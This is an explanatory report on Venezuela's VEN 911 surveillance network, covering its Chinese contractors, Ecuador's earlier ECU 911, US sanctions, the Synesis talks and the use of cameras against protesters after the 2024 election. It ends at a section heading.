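# Venezuela's VEN 911 system and its Chinese-built surveillance cameras

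## What VEN 911 is, and Ecuador's earlier ECU 911

VEN 911 is Venezuela's national emergency-call and video-surveillance service. Operators in its command centers answer calls, send out police, firefighters and ambulances, and watch cameras on streets, squares and highways. The government launched it in 2013 along with a camera program, the Integrated Monitoring and Assistance System (SIMA), for which it hired a Chinese state company, China National Electronics Import and Export Corporation (CEIEC). Officials present the service as a response to crime and accidents. *Watch the Watchers* (Azpúrua and Puyosa, 2026), a study by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and the Venezuelan digital-rights group Conexión Segura y Libre, argues that the state has also used the network for political control. The interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, has said that street cameras helped to identify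 protesters in 2024. According to the study, no Venezuelan legal framework governs who may view the footage or for what purpose.

### From the call to the recording

Emergency platforms of this kind follow much the same sequence everywhere. Someone dials the emergency number or presses a panic button in the street, or an operator notices something on a screen. The operator then records the place and type of incident and, if there is a camera nearby, checks its picture. In Caracas, a foundation attached to the mayor's office has installed panic buttons in squares and at bus stops, made by the Chinese camera manufacturer Hikvision.

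That picture travels as data over a network, often a fiber-optic one. A fixed camera covers one view, while an operator in the command center can turn and zoom a pan-tilt-zoom camera with a joystick. A recorder saves the video to disk while the live image goes to the center, where management software displays feeds from hundreds of cameras on one set of screens. The operator then passes the incident to the appropriate responders. In Venezuela that often means a patrol in one of the Peace Quadrants, small police territories with fixed patrols. The government reorganized its security policy around these territories in 2019. The footage stays on the disks until someone deletes it or newer footage overwrites it. Venezuela has published no rule on how long footage should be kept. Security officials told Azpúrua and Puyosa that they keep recordings for between ninety days and six months, though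 practice probably varies widely.

Software can add three kinds of analysis to this chain, and they are worth keeping apart because they prove different things about a system.

Facial recognition compares a face in an image with stored faces to suggest an identity. The program finds the face, converts it to a list of numbers describing its features, and measures how close that list is to those of known people. It produces a score or a ranking of candidates, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as a match. A lower threshold produces more false matches. The method also needs a reasonably sharp picture and a database of photographs, neither of which comes with the camera, so a sales brochure that lists "facial recognition" is weak evidence that police are using it. Azpúrua and Puyosa call the comprehensive use of facial recognition in Venezuela uncertain.

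License plates are easier for software to recognize, since they carry a small set of characters in a standard layout. The software reads the plate, logs it with the time and the camera's location, and can check it against a list of wanted vehicles. It keeps the entry even when nothing matches, and over some weeks the entries become a fairly good record of where a car has been.

Retrospective search means searching recorded footage for a person or a vehicle. An officer can do this manually, by choosing a street corner and an hour and watching the recording, or can use analysis software to search many cameras at once for a face or a license plate. Either way, once the police identify someone, they can trace that person's past movements and the people they met, as far back as the recordings are kept.

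Emergency dispatch and spying can use the same camera network. A dispatcher might open the camera at a crossing to see how many people are hurt, and an intelligence officer with an account on the same server could open it to see who has come to a meeting. The difference between these uses lies in who holds an account, whether the system logs what they view, and whether anyone outside the police reads the logs. In Chacao, a Caracas municipality that runs its own Hikvision system, the mayor and other officials can watch live feeds on tablets, so giving more people access is not technically difficult. Azpúrua and Puyosa say only that VEN 911 "appears to operate as a hub" for the interior ministry and for SEBIN and DGCIM, the civilian and military intelligence agencies.

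### Venezuela before 2013

Cameras entered Venezuelan security policy in 2007, six years before the Chinese contract. Cuba was the first foreign partner in modernizing the country's older emergency number, 171. Between 2009 and 2013 the government allotted about $80 million from its bilateral agreement with Cuba to the 171 Security and Emergency Response Center, which Azpúrua and Puyosa describe as the direct predecessor of VEN 911. Cuba also took part in plans for a national citizen-security system and for centers for the 171 service in five states: Aragua, Barinas, Falcón, Portuguesa and Trujillo. Azpúrua and Puyosa found no clear evidence that any of these projects were fully carried out. Venezuela therefore did not get the idea of a state emergency center with cameras from China, though most of the equipment later came from there.

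### How Ecuador got ECU 911

People said many of the same things about Ecuador's earlier system, ECU 911, as they now say about VEN 911. The fullest account of ECU 911's origins is *La cooperación entre Ecuador y China en tecnologías de seguridad* (Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane, 2023), an article in the Latin American security journal URVIO. In 2008 the government of Rafael Correa, a left-wing president who wanted less dependence on the United States, set up a technical commission of security officials and naval personnel. It studied urban security systems in Argentina, Brazil, China, England, Spain and the United States. Officials also visited the system Beijing had used for the 2008 Olympics, and liked it. China offered to finance something similar on the condition that CEIEC build it.

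A second commission went to Beijing in January 2011 to settle terms. The China Development Bank lent an estimated $240 million, and CEIEC began work that May, according to the Belt and Road Portal's *ECU911 System in Ecuador*, an official Chinese account. Correa opened the first center on February 6, 2012, in Samborondón, next to Guayaquil. Fifteen more had opened by 2016, for a total of two national, five zonal and nine local centers. The plan was to replace several patchy emergency numbers with a single number for police, fire, health, traffic, disaster and military services.

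ECU 911 ran about 4,600 cameras in 2016 and later some 6,400, far more than the 136 public cameras Quito had in 2008 or the 205 Guayaquil had in 2005. It also handled around 62 million calls between 2012 and 2016, of which 10 million were emergencies that needed a response. According to the Chinese portal, it sent help within three minutes in more than 87% of cases. Claims that it cut crime are shakier. *Chinese technology improves Ecuador's emergency reaction capability*, an article that cites Ecuadorian government data, says crime fell by 24% after the system opened. But Autonomía Digital's *The Impact of China's Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026) points out that police reform and social programs took place in the same years, and that the country went through a wave of violence from 2020 with the cameras in place.

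CEIEC integrated the hardware and wrote the software that connects the centers. Most of the hardware was Chinese, though the storage devices came from the American company Hewlett Packard. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, was another supplier, according to TechNode's *China faces criticism for surveillance systems sold to Ecuador* (2019). Ecuadorians have always operated the system.

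### The dispute over spying

In April 2019, Paul Mozur, Jonah Kessel and Melissa Chan published *Made in China, Exported to the World*, a New York Times investigation of ECU 911. They found that the footage went to both the police and the domestic intelligence agency. The agency had a reputation for political violence against the opposition, according to IAPP's summary of the article, *Chinese technology aids surveillance worldwide*. OODA Loop's 2019 summary, also titled *Made in China, Exported to the World*, reports that the agency had round-the-clock access to 4,300 cameras. The reporters doubted that the system did much to fight crime, because it had too few cameras and too few people to watch them. They wrote that Venezuela, Bolivia and Angola had bought similar systems.

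That same month Lenín Moreno, Correa's successor, said the previous government had perversely used ECU 911 for espionage, according to Global Voices' *‘We are living under constant video surveillance in Ecuador’* (2022). Moreno had come to power with Correa's support and then broken with him, so he was accusing a political enemy, but as president he had access to the files.

Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane reject the Times article as biased. They argue that the reporters took the Moreno government's side in a domestic feud, spoke to nobody from Correa's government, and ignored the local demand for security that had led to the project. They also interviewed an official of the intelligence secretariat, who denied that ECU 911 was used to watch citizens. The official conceded that the agency could see the video, but said it rarely did so and found it of little strategic use. For daily analysis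 it used Watson, a product of the American company IBM. Both sides therefore agree that the agency had access to the video, but disagree about how often it used that access and against whom. Neither a hostile president nor the agency itself is a reliable source on that, so viewing logs would help, if they exist.

### Ecuador's system up to 2026

Ecuador's partnership with CEIEC weakened before the scandal. CEIEC's technical support ran until December 2018, and Ecuador did not renew it because officials thought the new price was arbitrary and unreasonable. In November 2020 the United States sanctioned CEIEC over its work in Venezuela, which made a new contract even harder to negotiate because Ecuador uses the US dollar. A former director said CEIEC had handed over the software's source code, but Ecuadorian technicians never modified it themselves. An ECU 911 official told Álvarez-Velasco and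 Vila-Seoane that updating the system without CEIEC would mean replacing all of the equipment.

It is hard to say how much of ECU 911 is broken. Autonomía Digital writes that more than 17% of the cameras stopped working from 2022. That figure closely resembles one that Pamela Aguirre, a member of the National Assembly, gave in May 2021, but she said that 17% of the cameras, about 1,000, had passed their service life, and cameras that old may still work. The evidence is firmer for Quito, where the city supplied 250 new cameras in March 2023 to replace worn-out ones. ECU 911 controlled 706 cameras there at the time, according to Primicias' *En Quito, 250 cámaras obsoletas de videovigilancia serán reemplazadas* (2023).

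The network has also grown by connecting cameras that other bodies own. President Daniel Noboa's Decree 397 of 2024 ordered municipalities to give ECU 911 access to their systems. It allows video surveillance only where there are signs of a crime, according to Primicias' *Cámaras de videovigilancia de los municipios serán controladas por el ECU 911*. By August 2026, about 21,000 municipal cameras from 50 local governments were connected, according to Merizalde's *Alrededor de 21 mil cámaras de municipios están interconectadas al ECU 911* (2026). That is several times the number that CEIEC's system ever had. In July, ECU 911's director told an Assembly committee that the service reaches these cameras on demand (Romero Páez, 2026, *Cámaras de Segura EP*). A month earlier, the director had asked for access to private cameras too, in specific cases and within the law (Asamblea Nacional del Ecuador,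 *ECU 911 plantea integrar cámaras públicas y privadas para fortalecer la seguridad*). In August, the interior ministry took over Quito's own camera center. Teleamazonas' *Ministerio del Interior asume control del centro de cámaras de seguridad* (2026) attributes the takeover to contracts that had been stuck since January and weaknesses in the data centers.

Ecuador is slowly introducing rules for such systems. On February 12, 2026, its data-protection authority issued a general rule on personal data in artificial-intelligence systems (SPDP, 2026). Operators must tell people about the system, assess its impact beforehand, keep a register of what it does with their data, and audit it. People also keep their right not to be subject to decisions based wholly or partly on automated assessment. The rule's text sets neither strict retention limits nor new conditions for facial recognition, although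 Autonomía Digital says it does both. The rule would presumably cover facial recognition, as a system that processes personal data, but cameras that record without such software fall outside it. It also allows statutes to make exceptions, which makes a video-surveillance bill that the Assembly was studying in June 2026 somewhat important. In January, the authority accepted a visible sign as sufficient notice of ordinary filming by public bodies, according to EY's *Absolución de consulta planteada a la Superintendencia de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026).

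### Is China exporting a model?

Like Ecuador and Venezuela, most Latin American countries have surveillance equipment from Chinese companies, including CEIEC, Huawei, ZTE and Dahua. By 2019 Bolivia had bought CEIEC's BOL-110 system, which, like ECU 911, links cameras to the coordination of emergency services. In 2008 Uruguay, a democracy, signed an emergency-call agreement with ZTE, a telecommunications company that Venezuela also later hired.

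Some Western analysts think China is exporting a way of governing through such sales. Adrian Shahbaz of Freedom House, an American organization that monitors political rights, told the Times that China was selling these systems "as the future of governance". In their view, cheap credit tied to a Chinese supplier, training in China and software built for central control push the buyer to govern more as China does. Autonomía Digital takes a similar view. It writes that hundreds of Ecuadorian officials trained in China between 2011 and 2025, on courses that promoted social stability and control of the digital space as well as technical skills.

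Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane call the claim unsubstantiated. They read official documents, press coverage and research on the period from 2013 to 2022, and interviewed decision-makers. They argue that Ecuador had its own idea of what it wanted before it bought the system. Its officials modelled the camera practices on Britain's and the emergency line on that of the United States, and wrote the operating procedures with the local services that would use them. Only a small group of technicians trained in China, where they learned how to run the equipment. Britain's College of Policing also trained camera operators.

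This is a useful corrective and is persuasive about the system's design, but it has limits. All five interviewees quoted in the article were serving or former officials, three of them from ECU 911 itself, and people who built a system seldom describe it as an instrument of repression. The article criticizes the Times for hearing only one side, but it relies largely on the other. As evidence of transparency, it cites the resolutions and administrative reports that ECU 911 publishes, which tell us little about who watched which camera. The fact that Ecuadorians shaped the system also doesn't show that nobody used it against opponents, since a government can do that without Chinese advice. The article's own findings on CEIEC's software and prices also show that Ecuador had much less control after the purchase than before it.

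The two camps may be answering different questions. Chinese money and a ready-made package let Ecuador build a national camera network sooner than it could have alone, but left it dependent on one firm. Ecuador's government was responsible for deciding who could see the footage. Uruguay is sometimes a useful reminder that democracies buy from the same companies, but it is a weak test because its emergency-call agreement involves far less surveillance than a national camera network.

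The two systems' shared contractor, CEIEC, and similar design are well documented. Both systems link emergency calls to cameras and arrange their centers in national and lower tiers. CEIEC also probably used Ecuador's system to sell Venezuela its own. Ecuador's first center opened the year before Venezuela signed with CEIEC, and Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane write that the company used ECU 911 as a success story to sell similar, smaller projects to Bolivia and Venezuela. Their references describe CEIEC's projects there but don't show how it won them, and "smaller" can hardly be right for Venezuela, whose contract promised 30,000 cameras. *Chinese technology improves Ecuador's emergency reaction capability* goes further and presents both deals as a result of Ecuador's success, including its rise in a security ranking by 2015, but Venezuela had signed two years before that. None of these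 accounts provides a common specification or shows that the two countries run the same software, so they don't support the word "replicas" in TechNode's paraphrase of the Times.

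## The 2013 contract with CEIEC and what was built by 2023

On August 21, 2013, Interior Minister Miguel Rodríguez Torres told reporters that Venezuela would install 30,000 security cameras. Most would go up in Caracas, along with other real-time sensors, and police would use the material in criminal investigations, according to AFP's *Venezuela to install 30,000 cameras to combat crime* (2013). The government said the cameras were a response to crime. Official statistics recorded 16,000 murders in 2012 and 3,400 in the first three months of 2013.

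The program began with a pilot in Petare, a poor district in the eastern Caracas municipality of Sucre, which the opposition then governed. That autumn the minister appeared with CEIEC's representatives and promised that Sucre's cameras would be working in November. AFP reported that he hoped to extend the program to 16 cities within two years.

*Boondoggle Chronicles*, a mocking post on Caracas Chronicles, an English-language site about Venezuelan politics, asked whether anyone had studied how many cameras the country needed and why there had been no public bidding. It also asked what would happen to the cameras local governments already had, and whether the new ones would survive the country's blackouts. Fourteen months later the minister was talking about 50,000 cameras, which casts doubt on whether the first figure came from a careful study.

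### The price and the money

Rodríguez Torres, the official in charge, put the cost at about $1.06 billion. Azpúrua and Puyosa give $1.2 billion, citing an article of October 28, 2013, in Diario La Voz, a Venezuelan newspaper that also carried the AFP report with the lower figure. Neither account cites the text of the contract, so it is hard to tell whether the difference reflects extra work or a mistake. Global Voices' *Is China exporting its surveillance state to Venezuela?* reports that Venezuela paid CEIEC $1 billion in 2013, but that is probably the value of the whole deal, since a buyer would be unlikely to pay in full during the first months of a two-year project.

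By the minister's figure, the contract price was about $35,000 per camera, but that also paid for national, regional and municipal command centers and a separate telecommunications network to connect them. Ecuador borrowed roughly $52,000 for each of the 4,600 cameras that ECU 911 had in 2016, so Venezuela's price wasn't obviously inflated, provided that CEIEC delivered everything.

It is less clear who lent the money. The minister said the project was part of the agreements that Nicolás Maduro reached in China in September 2013, a month after the announcement. At the time, most Chinese lending to Venezuela went through two joint funds, and Venezuela repaid the loans in oil. One fund made three-year loans at variable interest rates and renewed them as Venezuela paid, while the other made ten-year loans at fixed rates. Micolta and Piña (2023), in *Seguimiento de los fondos conjuntos chino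 venezolanos*, found that the loan agreements guaranteed Chinese companies a part in the projects. SIMA fits that pattern well, and the funds are the most likely source of its financing, but Micolta and Piña don't mention SIMA by name. They count one Chinese company working in internal security, without identifying it.

### What CEIEC and the government delivered

The SIMA program bought and installed equipment, and the VEN 911 service answered calls and used that equipment. In practice the two merged. Azpúrua and Puyosa credit CEIEC with restructuring all of VEN 911, including video, dispatch and data analysis, and by 2025 officials were counting the national cameras as VEN 911's.

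SIMA started operating in Sucre in 2013, the same year as the contract, and a Reuters photograph from that December shows a bank of working monitors at its Caracas headquarters. After that, the government's promises are better documented than the cameras it installed. *Venezuelan Public Safety Plan to Include Radar and Drones with Cameras* (2014) reports that in October 2014 Rodríguez Torres said Venezuela would have 50,000 cameras in April 2015, as well as drones with cameras and sensors that detect gunfire, all connected to the 911 service. This is a news report reposted on a political blog, so it is fairly weak evidence of the exact figure.

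The two-year deadline passed in the autumn of 2015. An undated report in the trade magazine Ventas de Seguridad describes VEN 911 and the Caracas municipal police discussing where to put cameras in public spaces restored by the mayor's office. They also planned a VEN 911 monitoring room at the mayor's headquarters. VEN 911 has had a coordination center in Baruta, another Caracas municipality, since 2016. There is little public record of the national program installing anything from then until 2023. The recorded additions are mostly small municipal ones, such as the first twenty cameras in Los Teques in 2022.

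Nobody has published a yearly count, so the best measure of the shortfall is from June 2025, when VEN 911's commander reported 3,920 working cameras, about 13% of the 30,000 originally promised. CEIEC may have installed more, since cameras break and the commander counted only those in operation. But a drop from 30,000 to fewer than 4,000 would require an extraordinary failure rate. Global Voices concludes that the parties never fully carried out the agreement, and gives this as one reason the project missed its goals.

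This outcome was common. Of the 82 projects that Micolta and Piña traced to the joint funds, 57% were unfinished or at a standstill. They found irregularities in 43 of the projects, most often a difference between what was planned and what was built. Oil prices and Venezuela's oil production both fell after 2014, and the country could no longer service its Chinese debt on the original terms. These financial problems may well have stopped SIMA too, but corruption or poor management could also have done so, and no audit of the contract is available to settle the question.

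When the government reorganized policing around the Peace Quadrants in 2019, it kept monitoring centralized in VEN 911. The quadrants officially belong to both the "Integral Defense of the Nation" and a system of public protection, so the same small territory serves both national defense and police work. The reform made VEN 911 more useful without new cameras, because operators now had a designated patrol to call for each place.

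### Did it reduce crime?

There appears to be no published evaluation of whether SIMA or VEN 911 reduced crime or shortened response times. Ecuador's government did publish response times and a crime figure for ECU 911, though the conclusions people drew from them are debatable.

Researchers could have properly tested whether the cameras affected crime by comparing crime figures in Sucre, which received its cameras first, with those in similar municipalities that were still waiting. Comparing national murder counts before and after 2013 would prove very little, because the official count was already running about 15% below the 2012 pace in early 2013, before the announcement, and the Peace Quadrants later changed how police patrolled. With so few of the promised cameras in place, any national effect would also be hard to detect.

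### CEIEC, Hikvision, Dahua and Huawei

CEIEC's role is the best documented, since the minister announced it with the company's representatives beside him. The company is one of China's largest military contractors and had sold Venezuela radars and command posts in 2005. In 2016 it also supplied a surveillance system for Venezuelan prisons. Azpúrua and Puyosa attribute to CEIEC both the overall design of VEN 911 and the mobile command units that appear in state media coverage of police operations. These units are vehicles with several cameras on a telescoping mast, and police can park them wherever there is no fixed camera.

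CEIEC probably designed the system and combined other companies' equipment, as it had in Ecuador. AFP called it the manufacturer of the 30,000 cameras, but that is doubtful because most of the cameras researchers have since identified in Venezuelan cities come from Hikvision and Dahua, two specialized Chinese manufacturers.

Hikvision's equipment is easy to recognize because mayors and police forces have posted pictures of its cameras, panic buttons and control-room screens. The company also supplies recorders and its own management software, HikCentral. Several municipalities outside the ruling party's control bought Hikvision systems too, so the brand alone does not show that a camera belongs to VEN 911.

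Researchers from Conexión Segura y Libre saw Dahua cameras in Petare and elsewhere. One common model, the IPC-HFW2541T-ZAS, is a mid-range commercial camera with a motorized zoom lens and infrared night vision. It can analyze video itself, for example to detect someone crossing a line or to tell a person from a vehicle. Azpúrua and Puyosa write that facial and license-plate recognition are integrated into the data going to VEN 911. However, they base their description of the camera on its technical specifications, which don't show what features VEN 911's operators have switched on.

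An observer also can't tell who sold a camera by seeing it on a pole. Hikvision and Dahua sell ordinary commercial products through distributors, and a city can buy them without any agreement with the manufacturer or the Chinese government.

Much less is known about Huawei's role. Azpúrua and Puyosa found signs in high-level agreements and workers' testimony that Huawei and a Chinese engineering company, China CAMC Engineering, were involved in projects linked to VEN 911. They call the extent of both companies' involvement unclear. *Venezuela's Digital Repression and Surveillance System* (Puyosa and Azpúrua, 2026), a July 2026 fact sheet for the US Congress, mentions only that Huawei expanded the national telecommunications backbone. That backbone may well carry camera images, but it also carries the country's general internet traffic.

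### What ZTE built

The main evidence on ZTE comes from a Reuters investigation by Angus Berwick, published in November 2018 and reprinted in the Taipei Times. Reuters reviewed confidential contracts and internal documents and interviewed dozens of current and former employees of ZTE, the Venezuelan government and the state telecommunications company Cantv.

Most of the investigation concerns the "fatherland card", an identity card that Maduro introduced in December 2016 and linked to welfare benefits. The card's database is part of what is now the Patria System. In May 2017 activists broke into the database and deleted officials' accounts, including Maduro's. Soon after, Maduro signed a $70 million contract with Cantv and a state bank for "national security" projects, to be financed partly by one of the joint funds with China. Under a related contract, ZTE was to build a central database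 and a payment app. According to employees and screenshots, the database held details of people's income, property, medical history, party membership and social media presence. It also recorded whether they had voted, though not for whom.

Privacy International's *Venezuela hires Chinese telco ZTE to implement ID database*, a short summary of the investigation, says ZTE was helping to develop such a system as early as 2008, which is a stronger claim than the article makes. Venezuelan officials visited ZTE in Shenzhen that year and saw its smart cards, but their government then hired a Cuban state company for $172 million to make cards, and that contract produced no results. The documented contract for ZTE's database dates from 2017.

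Reuters wrote only two sentences about the cameras. ZTE was helping the government build six emergency response centers to monitor major cities, according to a 2015 press release. In 2016, ZTE began centralizing video surveillance around the country, according to current and former employees. The centers were almost certainly part of VEN 911, though Reuters didn't use the name. This is decent evidence that ZTE worked on the system, but Reuters cited no contract for the video work, and it is unclear whether ZTE was CEIEC's subcontractor, took over unfinished parts of CEIEC's job, or worked on something separate.

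Su Qingfeng, the head of ZTE's Venezuelan unit, told Reuters that the company had sold servers for the database and was developing the payment app. He said it had broken no Chinese or local laws and had no part in how Venezuela collected or used cardholders' data. "We don't support the government," he said. "We are just developing our market." His published reply discusses the card but doesn't mention the cameras. According to Global Voices' *Venezuelans shudder at news of biometric ID deal with Chinese tech giant* (2018), the investigation prompted the US government to look into ZTE's role in Venezuela.

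Azpúrua and Puyosa go considerably further, writing that ZTE provided VEN 911's infrastructure. They describe two products on ZTE's website, a "smart city" package that connects city systems to software for analyzing large amounts of data and a government cloud that lets departments share data. From these they conclude that officials can cross-reference camera footage with the Patria database, intelligence files and records of intercepted communications. Later in the study, however, they list ZTE with Huawei and China CAMC among the companies whose involvement is unclear.

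The two passages contradict each other, and the more cautious one fits the evidence better. A product page shows what ZTE sells, but Azpúrua and Puyosa cite no contract or technical record showing that Venezuela bought either product. Even if it had, someone would still need to connect the databases and identify people from images, for instance by matching faces or tracing license plates to their owners. ZTE worked on both Patria and the emergency centers, which makes such a connection more plausible than if the two had unrelated suppliers, but it is still an inference. In the July 2026 fact sheet, Puyosa and Azpúrua tell Congress without qualification that ZTE built the "Smart City data layer" underpinning VEN 911, but they present no new document to support this stronger claim.

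### American sanctions and export restrictions

On November 30, 2020, the United States sanctioned CEIEC. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions CEIEC for Supporting the Illegitimate Maduro Regime's Efforts to Undermine Venezuelan Democracy*, the company had supported the Maduro government's "malicious cyber efforts" since 2017. The Treasury accused it of supplying Cantv with experts and a commercial version of the Great Firewall, the system China uses to filter and block websites.

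In the announcement, the Treasury accuses Cantv of several acts of digital repression. It says that in February 2019 Cantv redirected visitors from a website for humanitarian volunteers to a fake copy that collected their personal information, and that it restricted social media on January 5, 2020, the day of a leadership vote in the National Assembly. The Treasury doesn't explain what CEIEC contributed to each incident, and it doesn't mention cameras, SIMA or VEN 911. The sanctions are therefore poor evidence of how Venezuela used its video surveillance system, even though they target the company that designed it.

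According to Global Voices, Venezuela's government condemned the sanctions as an attack on a company that was providing services to the country, and Beijing called them interference and undue coercion. The article includes no reply from CEIEC. It cites independent experts who rejected a claim by pro-government media that the sanctions would harm internet access, saying that CEIEC's projects in Venezuela had nothing to do with internet infrastructure. That description seems to conflict with the Treasury's account of hardware and software for Cantv.

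These blocking sanctions freeze any property of CEIEC, or of a company it at least half owns, that is in the United States or held by Americans, and they generally forbid Americans to deal with either company. They also cover payments that pass through the United States, which can cause problems for foreign customers who pay in dollars. The Treasury allowed 45 days to wind down existing business.

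Hikvision and Dahua face a different restriction. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put them on its Entity List over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities in the Chinese region of Xinjiang. Exporters need a license to send listed companies American goods, software or technology. The listing can deprive a camera maker of American chips, but it does not freeze the company's assets or prevent Venezuela from buying its cameras. A listed company does not necessarily break any American rule by selling Chinese-made cameras to a Venezuelan city. Azpúrua and Puyosa describe CEIEC, Hikvision and Dahua as sanctioned, but they infer sanctions evasion only by CEIEC, from its continued operations.

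SIMA's deadline had passed five years before the sanctions, so they can't explain why it fell short, though they may have made repairs and expansion harder. Puyosa and Azpúrua say CEIEC still operates in Venezuela and want the US government to investigate, but they name no contract or delivery from after 2020.

### The talks with Synesis

Between 2021 and 2023 the interior ministry held talks with the Belarusian company Synesis about its Kipod software. The US and EU have sanctioned Synesis because Belarusian authorities have used Kipod against protesters. The program can search video for a face or a license plate, reconstruct a person's movements, and detect crowds, weapons, smoke and abandoned objects. In a demonstration for Venezuelan officials, Synesis illustrated smoke detection with a picture of protests in Caracas.

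At a 2021 meeting in Caracas, the ministry signed a memorandum with 24x7 Panoptes, the Synesis subsidiary that runs the system in Belarus. In November 2023 the director of VEN 911, Admiral Juan Carlos Oti Paituvi, visited the Minsk police monitoring center. BelTA's *Venezuelan admiral visits public security monitoring center in Minsk* (2023), a report by the Belarusian state news agency, describes an exchange of experience and mentions no purchase.

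BELPOL, a group of former Belarusian law-enforcement officers who oppose President Alexander Lukashenko, made the stronger claim in 2024 that the two sides had decided to introduce the system and that Synesis was already building it in Venezuela, according to Euroradio's *EU-sanctioned company Synesis helps Maduro regime in Venezuela*. BELPOL obtained a letter from the director of 24x7 Panoptes to Venezuela's interior minister, so it clearly had some access to the negotiations. Azpúrua and Puyosa used that letter but still concluded that nobody knows whether Venezuela acquired the software, or even whether a planned demonstration there took place. The EU's asylum agency, the EUAA, nevertheless cites their study when it says Belarus "reportedly supplied" the software.

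In the talks, the ministry wanted software that would integrate its video systems better and provide advanced facial recognition. It would have had little reason to look for this in Minsk if ZTE had already given VEN 911 a platform that did both well.

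## Use against protesters and the camera expansion of 2024 and 2025

After the presidential election of July 28, 2024, Venezuela's electoral council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner without publishing the tally sheets, and mass protests followed. Twenty-five people died in the crackdown, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2025). The authorities acknowledged detaining more than 2,220 people, and the UN investigators recorded at least 218 detained children and adolescents.

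Azpúrua and Puyosa write that Interior Minister Diosdado Cabello acknowledged on his television show on July 16, 2025, that security cameras had played a "key role in identifying protesters" during the demonstrations of July 29 to August 3, 2024. A longer passage they quote from the broadcast is vaguer. In it, Cabello complained that opposition supporters had provoked the police and then filmed only the officers' reaction. "Now there are cameras everywhere, so behave yourselves, they're watching you," he said.

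This was plainly a threat, but in these words Cabello didn't say that a camera had identified anyone, or mention VEN 911, facial recognition or any particular arrest. If anything, "now" suggests that there were fewer cameras during the protests. The main evidence that he confirmed the identifications is therefore the short phrase about a "key role", and Azpúrua and Puyosa don't quote the full sentence it came from.

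### How the police found protesters

According to the UN investigators, security forces arrested some people indiscriminately during or after protests, and targeted others individually in Operation Tun Tun ("Knock Knock") because they had protested or criticized the government. Once the temporary detention centers were full, the authorities opened case files that cited real or invented criticism of the government, reports from pro-government informers, or participation in protests.

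Cameras aren't on that list. They could have helped with the last item, which required identifying who had taken part, but so could a neighbor, a seized phone or a video the protesters had posted themselves. The investigators conducted 237 interviews and analyzed 364 pieces of evidence, but the Venezuelan government refused to cooperate, so they had little chance of learning what police had looked up on their screens.

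Other organizations also report more on phones and informers than on cameras. After the election, the government announced that people could use a new feature in VenApp, its app for reporting problems, to report protests and other dissent, according to Freedom House's *Venezuela*. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores, but people could still download it elsewhere. *Open letter on technology-enabled political violence in Venezuela*, from the international digital-rights group Access Now, describes phone interception, drones, the Patria card and informers, but not street cameras. It adds that official secrecy makes it impossible to tell how much overlap there was between the people informers reported and the people police detained.

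Venezuelan groups provide little evidence on cameras independent of Azpúrua and Puyosa's study. The human-rights organization Provea hosts *Los vigilantes en la mira* (Azpúrua and Puyosa, 2026), the Spanish edition of that study. Azpúrua and Puyosa cite the free-expression group Espacio Público on prosecutions for speech, including a doctor's 30-year sentence over a WhatsApp voice message. They cite the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights on the scale of the crackdown, not on identification by camera.

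The best-documented visual surveillance of the protests came from drones. On August 3, 2024, the opposition leader María Corina Machado arrived at a Caracas rally on a motorcycle with a hood over her face. A drone with a powerful zoom filmed her taking it off, and Delcy Rodríguez, then the vice president, posted the close-up online. Researchers at VE sin Filtro, Conexión Segura y Libre's monitoring program, documented at least twenty cases of drone use, mainly to film opposition rallies. The interior ministry had received its first drones under contracts associated with VEN 911, but it used them little and they now appear to be out of service. SEBIN flies newer models made by the Chinese company Autel. The drone footage doesn't show what VEN 911's street cameras contributed to the surveillance.

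Cameras probably helped police identify some protesters, as Cabello reportedly acknowledged, since the police had the footage and a strong motive to use it. But police could have made many of the arrests using informers, phones and social media alone, and no published case file links a 2024 protest arrest to a VEN 911 camera.

### Where the evidence on cameras comes from

Most of the detailed evidence comes from Azpúrua and Puyosa's study, a joint project of VE sin Filtro and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). It focuses on October 2023 to January 2026. The researchers collected government announcements, procurement records, leaked documents, journalism, and pictures that mayors and security forces had posted on social media. They also asked volunteers to document street cameras, though security risks limited this work, and interviewed technology experts, security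 officials and people who had experienced surveillance or detention.

These methods work well for identifying equipment, but less well for establishing who opened a recording and why. That usually requires access logs, court files or a witness from the control room. For Chacao the researchers had such a witness, an anonymous security official whose account nobody else can check.

The study's summary also makes a stronger claim than its body. It says that the state has "systematically weaponized" the cameras for political control, while the body often says that security forces "could" use them in certain ways. The evidence better supports the more cautious wording.

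### More cameras in 2025

The government installed cameras much faster in 2025 and also sought access to cameras it didn't own. On April 3, Cabello said that the 911 service was "linked with the cameras that shopping centers have" and with those of residential complexes. He didn't explain the link. It could be a live feed into a command center, which needs a network connection and compatible software, or an understanding that a mall's guards hand over recordings when police ask. A live feed would let an operator watch people without anyone at the mall knowing.

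In November, Cabello urged officials to cover most of the country with cameras. He told mayors to press private businesses to turn their cameras toward the street. This expands the network cheaply, because the businesses pay for the cameras and their upkeep. It also makes the state's reach harder to measure, because private cameras may not appear in official counts.

In June, the health minister, Magaly Gutiérrez, announced cameras for major hospitals that would watch patients and staff. She said they would prevent "sabotage", which she blamed on unspecified opposition elements. Azpúrua and Puyosa don't say whether the hospital cameras send their pictures to VEN 911.

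The mayor of Caracas, Carmen Meléndez, said in August that the city would put "smart cameras" at every traffic light and on every corner. She promised to photograph people who littered, track them down and punish them under a city ordinance. Libertador, the municipality she governs, had 774 cameras that June, so covering every corner would probably have required many times that number. By December 2026 the city was using cameras to check that residents put their garbage out at the permitted hours, 6 to 7 a.m. and 5 to 6 p.m., according to CiudadCCS's *Cámaras de seguridad garantizarán cumplimiento de normas en la ciudad*. CiudadCCS is the city's own newspaper, so the article is better evidence of the city's aims than of how well the cameras work.

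Other places received more conventional equipment. In December 2025, Cabello said that Sucre, where the SIMA pilot had begun, had more than 600 working cameras. The state company Cantv had installed many of them on a fiber-optic network and connected them to VEN 911. The state of Mérida received 18 rotating cameras and control consoles through VEN 911, according to *Gobernación de Mérida fortalece la seguridad* in Diario de Los Andes.

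### Guaicaipuro, Chacao and Trujillo

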